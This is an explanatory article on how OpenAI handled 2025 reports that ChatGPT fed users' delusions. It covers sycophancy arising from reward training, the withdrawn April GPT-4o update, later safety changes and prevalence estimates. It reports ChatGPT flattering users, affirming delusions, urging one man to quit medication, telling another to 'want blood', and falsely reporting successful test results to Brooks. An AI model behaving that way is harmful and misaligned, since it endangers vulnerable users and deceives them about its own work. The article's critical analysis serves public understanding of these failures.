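# OpenAI's responses to reports of ChatGPT-fueled delusions and mental health crises in 2025

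## What was reported in 2025, and what did OpenAI first say?

By late 2025, about 800 million people were using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT each week. During that year, The New York Times and other outlets reported that long conversations with ChatGPT had fed delusions, or false beliefs held firmly despite the evidence, in some users. Some of these users lost jobs or marriages, some went into psychiatric hospitals, and a few died. Journalists began to call such episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that may include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought. Some people in the reports also seemed to show mania, which is abnormally raised mood and energy, often with little sleep and grandiose ideas.

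OpenAI first responded with short statements to reporters. It then changed ChatGPT in August 2025, and in October it released estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. Most of the reported cases date from the months when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a widely cited press count in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a November Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The Times had by then found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The count can't be used to estimate a rate because it covers only the people reporters happened to find.

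### How training produces flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Much of it comes from training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. Engineers take a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on ideal answers from people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, reward signals score each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

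Users tend to like praise and being told they are right. A model rewarded for approval can therefore raise its score by agreeing with people who are wrong, even if nobody at the company wants it to flatter them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a rival AI company, that used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. In the study, preference models, which stand in for human raters during training, often scored a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake above a correct one.

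### The April update

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which compare results from groups of users given different versions. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

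HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", a hands-on test by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, rolling it out over 24 and 25 April.

Users complained at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law describes an exchange in which a user mentioned they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for "speaking your truth". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began to withdraw the update. The withdrawal took about a day.

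OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer post on 2 May explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI said it had made "the wrong call" in launching the update because of positive user reactions, despite testers' doubts.

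OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some had found the model "slightly" off. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI overrode a clearer warning than it acknowledged in its post.

The withdrawal also fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too "sycophant-y", and GG was one of those. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it had improved ChatGPT's maths, science and coding, and the company did not want to lose those gains.

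### Torres and Taylor

The first warnings reached OpenAI in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

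On 13 June the Times published an article by Kashmir Hill on users whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, had no history of mental illness, according to him and his mother. After asking ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a computer simulation, he came to believe that he lived in a false universe and could escape it by "unplugging his mind". ChatGPT advised him to give up his sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, take more ketamine and keep away from other people. It also told him that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT touts conspiracies, pretends to communicate with metaphysical entities*, Torres recalled one message that urged him to seek help, but it vanished, and ChatGPT blamed outside interference.

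Alexander Taylor, 35, lived in Port St. Lucie, Florida, and had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. His father told WPTV (*Port St. Lucie father warns of AI concerns*) that Taylor had started using AI to write a dystopian novel and then grew attached to a chatbot persona called "Juliet". In mid-April the chatbot generated messages in which Juliet said that someone was killing her and that he should take revenge. Taylor believed OpenAI had killed her. On 25 April he punched his father during an argument, and his father called the police. Taylor charged at the officers with a butcher's knife, and they shot him dead.

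Tom's Hardware wrongly reports that Taylor took his own life, though the error has a source. In WPTV's *Father of man killed in Port St. Lucie officer-involved shooting*, from the days after the death, the police chief mentioned threats of "suicide by cop", meaning provoking officers into shooting. Taylor's last messages to ChatGPT stated the same intention. His father says the police should have treated the call as a mental health crisis and sent a crisis team.

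ChatGPT's share in this death is hard to isolate. Al-Sibai's *ChatGPT Encouraged Man as He Swore to Kill Sam Altman* reports, from chat logs that Rolling Stone obtained, that Taylor had fed religious texts to three chatbots (ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek), had learned to get round safety limits and had secretly stopped his medication. When his father recalled the last argument for WPTV, he named Claude as the chatbot. But in the logs, ChatGPT also responded to Taylor's threats against Altman by telling him that he should be angry and "should want blood". Juliet "died" before the general release of HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew, so that update explains little of the case.

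### One statement for many stories

Days before the Times article, the technology site Futurism asked OpenAI whether it knew that people were having breakdowns while talking to ChatGPT and whether it had changed anything. OpenAI answered neither question. In its reply, which appears in Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025), OpenAI called ChatGPT a "general-purpose tool" and said it had built in safeguards to reduce the chance of reinforcing harmful ideas.

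In a more forthcoming statement to the Times, OpenAI said that ChatGPT can seem "more responsive and personal" than earlier technology, especially to vulnerable people, and that this raised the stakes. It said it was working to understand and reduce ways ChatGPT "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing ...".

OpenAI conceded here that the product may make a user's condition worse. But the word "existing" implies that the trouble began with the user, and Torres had no known history of such trouble. The phrase "negative behavior" also doesn't clearly cover beliefs, such as the belief that one can fly. OpenAI did not mention delusions or psychosis. It also did not mention sycophancy, although its 2 May post had listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns raised by the April update. It did not announce any product changes or say when it would make them.

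OpenAI then gave other outlets nearly the same statement. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Giving Exactly the Same Copy-Pasted Response* compares the versions sent to Rolling Stone for a story on Taylor, to Vox for one on users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, to the Wall Street Journal for one on a man who went to hospital three times after ChatGPT told him he had made a breakthrough in faster-than-light travel, and twice to Futurism itself. Over at least a month, the only difference in the core passage was whether OpenAI was working "to understand" or "to better understand" the problem.

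The charge of copy and paste is fair for those sentences, but OpenAI sometimes said more. Its statement in Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025), from late June, is much longer. In it, OpenAI described how its models point users who bring up suicide or self-harm towards professional help, and promised ways to measure ChatGPT's emotional effects. The company also told Futurism that it had hired a full-time clinical psychiatrist, and passed on remarks Altman had just made at a Times event. He said that when conversations go down a "rabbit hole", the company tries to "cut them off" or nudge the user towards another way of looking at the matter.

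OpenAI did not use the word "delusion" when describing its own product's failures until early August. Landymore's *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users* quotes the blog post in which the company wrote that in rare instances GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

### The Brooks transcript

Altman's remark describes something that a reader of a transcript can look for, and that same August the Times published a case with a complete one. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* carries the syndicated text. Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, starting on 6 May, about a week after OpenAI had restored GG. He gave the paper the whole record: 90,000 words of his own and more than a million of ChatGPT's. (Steven Adler, a former OpenAI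 safety researcher, later analysed it as well.)

Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began with a question about pi. When he offered loose thoughts on how physics models the world, ChatGPT called them "incredibly insightful". Within hours it was calling his ideas about numbers and time revolutionary. Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

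ChatGPT at first wrote real programs to test whether Brooks's formula could break encryption. When these made little progress, it falsely reported success and urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to the National Security Agency and called the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. When hardly anyone replied, ChatGPT told him it was because his findings were so serious. Brooks stopped believing ChatGPT after he described what had happened to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero.

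OpenAI saw parts of the transcript before publication. Its spokesperson answered that the company was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right". Brooks was not role-playing, since he asked 50 times whether what they were discussing was real. The term fits the chatbot better. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for the Times, compares chatbots to improvising actors because each reply builds on the scene so far. By that comparison, after days of talk about earth-shattering mathematics, advice to get some sleep would spoil the story. But a safeguard for role play will not help the user if only the chatbot is playing a role.

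Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT fits Altman's claim less well. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, found no sign that ChatGPT had tried to end the conversation or redirect it. It responded to Brooks's distress only after the illusion had broken and he had written that his mental health was "2000x worse". Altman spoke some weeks after the conversation ended, so a safeguard added in June would not appear in it, but he did not mention one, and neither did the company in its statements.

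OpenAI's customer support was franker with Brooks than the company was with any newspaper in those months. After reporting what had happened, he received several formulaic replies, then one that seemed to come from a person. It acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement".

Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI, also defended the company to the Times, saying it optimises ChatGPT for retention, meaning that people return regularly, and not for hours of continuous use. The distinction is sensible, but it is less comforting after April, when HH did well on retention.

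Other companies' chatbots had the same problem. The Times gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of the conversation, fewer than 20 messages at a time, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had earlier been able to break Brooks's delusion because he described the whole fantastic story in his first message. The test is too small to show how often each model fails, but it suggests that a conversation's accumulated history causes much of the harm. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries material from old chats into new ones, may extend that history.

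### Fed or caused?

The technology blogger John Gruber objected to the June article the day it came out. Gruber (2025) wrote that the Times had plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. Torres was already taking ketamine and drugs for sleep and anxiety, and he brought up the simulation himself. Gruber criticized the story for portraying software as making a healthy man sick, but he did not defend ChatGPT's answers.

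The evidence available in June supported his point, and the later cases do not fully refute it. Brooks had no history of mental illness either. Vasan saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" in his transcript and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and the therapist he began seeing in July did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan was judging from the transcript made at the time, while the therapist saw Brooks in person two months later. Some of Brooks's friends also came to believe in the discovery, which suggests that a fluent chatbot may be able to persuade ordinary people of something false about a subject they do not understand.

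There was little better evidence on cause. The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks* reports that the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had predicted such delusions in 2023, saw a sharp rise in reports from April 2025. He cited emails from users and families, and monthly views of his old article, which rose from about 100 to over 1,300. Press coverage could explain both. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most, but this may be because unhappy people use it more.

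The Times is suing OpenAI for using its copyrighted work, as the paper disclosed in the Brooks article, which is a reason to check the evidence behind its reporting. Its account of Brooks is based on a full export of his chats, and OpenAI disputed none of it in the comment the paper printed.

Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who reviewed conversations for Futurism, thought that a chatbot could act as "the wind of the psychotic fire" for someone already vulnerable. The greatest danger he could imagine from the technology was a bot telling a patient to stop medication. According to studies cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 5 to 15 per cent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. A company that admits its product may "amplify" such thinking already has most of the reason it needs to act, whether or not the product caused it.

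## What did OpenAI change in August 2025, and did GPT-5 flatter users less?

On 4 August 2025, about seven weeks after the Times article on Torres, OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT. Three days later it replaced GPT-4o with a new default model, GPT-5. By OpenAI's measures, GPT-5 flattered users roughly two-thirds less than GPT-4o. But OpenAI had not yet published any test of how GPT-5 responded to delusions. Within days, it promised to make GPT-5 warmer because many users disliked the new model.

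### The post of 4 August

OpenAI announced the first changes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it admitted that GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion". It called such failures rare and gave no figure. It said it was developing tools to detect distress so that ChatGPT could point people to help. Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) welcomed the post, but the headline overstates the admission. OpenAI had conceded only that ChatGPT failed to recognise delusions, not that it caused them.

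One change took effect that day, a pop-up reminder during long sessions. It opens with "Just checking in" and then asks, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which clearly says yes to a break. OpenAI didn't say how long a session must last before the reminder appears, only that it would keep adjusting the timing so that reminders felt natural.

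OpenAI also promised to change how ChatGPT handles personal decisions. If someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons, but leave the decision to them. Such a rule might have mattered for Torres, whom ChatGPT had advised on his medication. OpenAI said the new behaviour would arrive "soon", but its next two posts on mental health gave no release date, so outsiders can't easily tell when users got it.

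OpenAI also said in the post that more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners, had helped it write rubrics (scoring guides) for judging ChatGPT's replies in conversations with many turns. A rubric can show where a model fails, but users notice a difference only once OpenAI trains a model on the results.

### The council and the trusted contact

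On 4 August, OpenAI also promised an advisory group of experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. It named the members on 14 October in its post *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The council had eight members, including people from Stanford and Oxford, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* in Becker's Behavioral Health. OpenAI's page now lists six, none from either university.

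The council can only advise, and OpenAI wrote that it remains responsible for its own decisions. ICT&Health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) relayed criticism from the technology site Ars Technica that the council had no suicide prevention specialist. Psychosis is also a gap, since none of the six biographies mentions it. The members work on subjects such as children's media use, digital treatment of depression and anxiety, and public health.

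According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisors unanimously opposed the company's planned "Adult Mode" in January 2026, partly because AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependency.

OpenAI raised the idea of a trusted contact feature in a later post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August. It said it was exploring ways for ChatGPT to reach a friend or relative chosen by the user. In February 2026, OpenAI promised the feature "soon" in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It began releasing the feature on 7 May with *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

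An adult user nominates another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated monitoring finds talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. OpenAI's target is to do this within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the danger is serious, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up but includes none of the conversation.

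Alerting a nominated contact does little for delusions, because only talk of self-harm triggers the alert. Brooks's belief in his discovery would not have triggered one unless he had also talked about harming himself. Someone who believes that only ChatGPT understands them may also never nominate a contact.

### Do break reminders work?

No published test of ChatGPT's break reminder seems to exist. The nearest evidence is a discouraging study of TikTok's break reminders and daily time limits by two marketing researchers, Christopher Newman and Emma Galvan. The University of Mississippi's *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage* (2025) reports that users who were less sceptical of advertising opened the app more often and stayed longer. They took the reminders as a sign that TikTok was sincere and trusted it more. The sceptical users mostly ignored them. People with chatbot-fueled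 delusions trust the chatbot a great deal, so they may respond more like the less sceptical users, though nobody has tested this.

Stricter limits also did poorly in experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being*. Only 10 per cent of the 346 people in groups with a time limit kept below 30 minutes a day in even one week. The researchers then gave 229 young adults a looser limit of an hour and sent them daily reminders. Those assigned to cut back did so a little, but the difference was not statistically significant.

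OpenAI had some reason to worry about heavy use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports two studies that the company ran with the MIT Media Lab. In one, OpenAI used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in more than three million conversations, and collected 4,076 survey replies from users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Some were exceptionally heavy users and the others were a random sample. The two groups gave similar answers, though the heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

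In the other study, a trial, researchers asked 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive or unhealthy use. Most participants did little more than the minimum. The heaviest users ended the month with less social contact, more dependence and more problematic use than they started with.

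The trial can't show whether these people would have done better with less ChatGPT, because participants chose how much time to spend on it. Those who had less social contact at the start tended to use it slightly more. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was -0.22, so time accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Phang and colleagues note that the link holds in MIT's companion paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which adjusts for people's starting level of social contact. But someone who lost a job in the second week might both withdraw from friends and talk to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. OpenAI and MIT said in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) that the findings on extended daily use were correlations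 and "not causal".

A later trial did randomly assign people to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Their mood and wider well-being did not measurably change. Heavy users gained no more from stopping than light users did, which counts against the idea that time spent on AI is what matters. But most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and two weeks without it is a far stronger treatment than a pop-up.

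Session length may be the wrong target for break reminders. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see their own dependence on AI, found that those who felt dependent differed from the others in how often they used chatbots, but not significantly in how long their sessions lasted. A person who opens ChatGPT forty times a day for five minutes each time might never see a reminder.

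None of this research measured delusions. An interruption might still be useful for someone like Brooks, who averaged about 14 hours a day with the chatbot, though it would have had to draw him away while the chatbot was telling him that the world's encryption was at risk.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to flatter less

GPT-5 addressed the cause more directly. It is a set of models, with a router that picks between them. The fast model, which OpenAI calls gpt-5-main, succeeds GPT-4o and answers most questions, while gpt-5-thinking reasons at length before it answers harder ones.

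In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI explains that changing the system prompt, its first remedy in April, affects a model's replies less than further training does. For GPT-5, it therefore scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ones, and used the scores as a reward signal in training to make flattering replies less likely. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI adds that it included training examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily, and taught GPT-5 not to.

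OpenAI first tested for sycophancy offline, with a fixed set of messages that could draw out a bad reply. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. In the launch post, OpenAI says sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent, so the score seems to be the share of replies that were sycophantic. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

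These are large falls, and they appeared in both the fixed test and the live one, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have merely learned the answers to a particular set of questions. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, a harder baseline to beat than the withdrawn HH.

The bigger weakness is that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on nearly the same thing it had trained the model to do. If the scoring method detects gushing praise but misses quieter agreement with a false claim, training will remove the praise and leave the agreement, and a test scored in a similar way will show an improvement. OpenAI did not publish the scoring method, so outsiders could not check for this. It also did not say how common sycophancy had been in live conversations before the reduction. If 8 per cent of replies had been sycophantic, a 75 per cent reduction would leave 2 per cent, which is a lot of replies for a product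 with hundreds of millions of users.

Flattery is only part of the problem in the delusion cases. A model could stop calling people geniuses and still report false test results to them, as ChatGPT did to Brooks. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it was still working on emotional dependency and mental distress. It said these were hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare, and that it did not yet have reliable benchmarks to share.

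### The claim of 26 August

OpenAI published its first figure on mental health less than three weeks later, in the post where it raised the idea of a trusted contact. It said GPT-5 had reduced "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25 per cent compared with GPT-4o. It did not define an emergency or a non-ideal reply, or say how many replies it had examined or how often GPT-4o had failed. If the figure is accurate, up to three-quarters of the poor replies remained. The improvement was much smaller than the one for sycophancy, which suggests that making a model less flattering is not enough to make it good in a crisis.

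In the same post, OpenAI imagined a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically announces that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "may not recognize this as dangerous or infer play", and could subtly reinforce the idea by showing curiosity. The user's behavior looks a lot like mania. OpenAI said its early safeguards had given priority to acute self-harm. It promised an update to GPT-5 that would bring such a user back to reality, and released it on 3 October. It also admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

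In the meantime, OpenAI said on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as gpt-5-thinking instead of the fast model, whichever the user had picked. Its tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

### Users wanted GPT-4o back

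Many users disliked GPT-5. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from each ChatGPT account when the account received GPT-5, without a deprecation period, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth "that felt... human". Other users complained that GPT-5 was slower and gave shorter answers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025).

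OpenAI relented within days, and Altman said that GPT-4o would return for subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August every paying user could choose it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to Willison. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman also planned a "warmer" personality for GPT-5. OpenAI revised GPT-5 on 15 August.

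The return of GPT-4o weakened the August changes. Most users now had a less sycophantic model, but the people most attached to the old one could pay to keep it, and they presumably included some of the users OpenAI had most reason to worry about. OpenAI measured GPT-5's published scores before the launch, so they describe the version that most users had for about a week before OpenAI revised it.

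People could miss GPT-4o without being unwell. Many prefer a friendly tone, and a model can be warm without endorsing a user's delusions. But OpenAI knew that warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate, since it acknowledged in its launch post that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction. GPT-4o stayed available to paying users until 13 February 2026, when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice.

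### Retention, engagement and "Code Orange"

In the post of 4 August, OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention, and that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Vallone made the same distinction between retention and engagement, or hours of use. The distinction makes commercial sense for a company that sells subscriptions, because a subscriber who uses ChatGPT more costs more to serve but pays the same.

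In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's internal messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

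The goal of raising daily active users is consistent with the August post. The figure counts how many people come back, which OpenAI had said it tracks, and the company could raise it by winning new customers without keeping anyone online for longer. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, repeated to the Times the defence that people return to what is useful. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

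Counting return visits doesn't separate healthy engagement from unhealthy engagement. Someone who opens ChatGPT every morning to write code and someone who opens it to hear more about the simulation he believes he is trapped in each count as one daily active user. HH did well on that measure. Young adults' answers in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* also suggest that returning often is more closely tied to feeling dependent than long sessions are. To back up its August claim, OpenAI would need to measure whether people got what they came for, but it has published no such figures, though it has published some for sycophancy.

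Turley's October memo also shows that at least one senior manager saw the safer model as a commercial problem. That month, Altman announced that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again, with a choice of personalities and, for adults, erotic conversations. Psychiatric Times had argued in August that OpenAI would keep its promises only as long as bad publicity and lawsuits made safety good business. The memo shows strong commercial pressure against keeping those promises, but it does not prove that argument, since OpenAI kept releasing safety updates that autumn.

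## What do the October 2025 figures, including the 0.07%, show?

On 14 October 2025, Altman claimed in a post on X that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues, but he gave no figures. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes the post, in which he wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution, that this had made it worse for the many users without such problems, and that it could now relax most of the restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) described the work as complete, which goes further than Altman's claim because mitigating a problem only means making it less severe.

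OpenAI published the figures thirteen days later in a post on its website. They are good evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved between August and October. They give only a rough idea of how many users were in trouble, and they don't show whether that number was rising or falling.

### The 3 October update

The figures concern an update to GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 3 October. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), staff wrote "taxonomies" for the update, detailed guides that describe sensitive conversations and the desirable and undesirable replies to them. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the research. Some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, and others rated different models' replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 further to bring its replies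 closer to the taxonomies.

OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. ChatGPT should now avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may relate to distress, respond safely and with empathy to possible signs of delusion or mania, and respect the user's relationships with other people. OpenAI calls these longstanding goals that it has made more explicit. Besides changing the model, it expanded access to crisis hotlines and rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models. The rerouting matters because the new training applied to GPT-5, but paying users could still choose GPT-4o.

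The post includes an example of the new behaviour. After many earlier messages, a user writes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT thanks the user, acknowledges the fear and replies, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It explains that stress can make ordinary things feel hostile, and suggests breathing slowly and naming five things in view. It also recommends contacting a mental health professional, a doctor, a trusted friend or the American crisis line.

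Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times and never got an answer as plain as the one in OpenAI's example. But OpenAI chose that example, and believing that one's thoughts are being stolen is a well-known sign of psychosis. Brooks's belief that he had made a mathematical discovery would be harder for a model to recognise as a delusion, because people do sometimes make such discoveries.

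The sample reply also ends with "Let's keep talking" and a question about what feels most frightening. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* criticised another sample for a similar ending. In it, a user says they like talking to AI more than to people, and ChatGPT praises human company, then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. A frightened person may be safer if they keep talking, but asking users what they like about talking to a chatbot seems a poor way to reduce their attachment to it.

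### How many users?

OpenAI estimated that around 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people. Platformer and The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* both reported that number.

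The estimate counts people whose messages suggest that they may be having a mental health crisis, not people with a diagnosis. Some of them will have been ill before they used ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't measure how many delusions the chatbot reinforced or caused. It may also leave out people like Brooks, because OpenAI's taxonomy treats "isolated delusions" as a less severe sign than psychosis or mania, and it is unclear from the post whether the 0.07 per cent includes users who show only that sign.

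OpenAI separately estimated that 0.15 per cent of users seem unusually attached to ChatGPT and that 0.15 per cent explicitly indicate possible suicidal plans or intent. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

The 0.01% share of messages suggests how much these users write about such things. Because 0.01 is a seventh of 0.07, a flagged user sends on average about a seventh as many worrying messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, a flagged user sends about three worrying ones. Most flagged users were therefore probably not in very long conversations like Brooks's, although a few may have sent hundreds of worrying messages.

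Detection is a larger source of uncertainty. In a footnote, OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are a real concern, and recall, the share of real cases its system finds. To find a useful share of real cases, it has to accept some false alarms. When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the system wrongly flags only a small share of healthy people, because there are far more healthy people.

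An example makes the size of the problem clear. It is only illustrative, since OpenAI published neither error rate. Take a million users, of whom the detector flags 700, and suppose that it catches 80 per cent of true cases. If *T* is the number of true cases and *f* is the share of all other users that it flags by mistake, then:

0.8 × *T* + *f* × (1,000,000 − *T*) = 700

If the detector wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of other users (*f*), about 100 of the 700 flags per million users are false and 600 are real. If it also catches 80 per cent of true cases, the number of true cases per million (*T*) is 600 ÷ 0.8, or 750. If *f* is instead 0.06 per cent, about 600 flags are false and only 100 are real, so *T* is 125. Across 800 million users, these two estimates come to 600,000 and 100,000 people. The estimate rises if the detector misses more cases. If *f* is 0.01 per cent but the detector catches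 only 40 per cent of true cases, *T* is 1,500, or 1.2 million people in all.

OpenAI may have corrected its estimate for such errors, but the post doesn't mention a correction. It does warn that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt with fairly little work by having clinicians read a few hundred flagged conversations and publishing whether six in seven or one in seven were real. Finding out how many cases the detector misses would take more work, because someone would have to search for them among millions of ordinary conversations.

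OpenAI's 0.07 per cent measures something different from the rates of mental illness in the general population. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia and one in 200 has bipolar disorder, the illness most closely associated with mania. Together that is about 0.8 per cent, more than ten times OpenAI's figure. But the WHO estimates include everyone who lives with these illnesses, most of whom are not psychotic or manic in any particular week, while OpenAI's figure includes only people who show signs of an emergency to a chatbot. The gap therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT's users are healthier than other people, or that the chatbot does them no harm.

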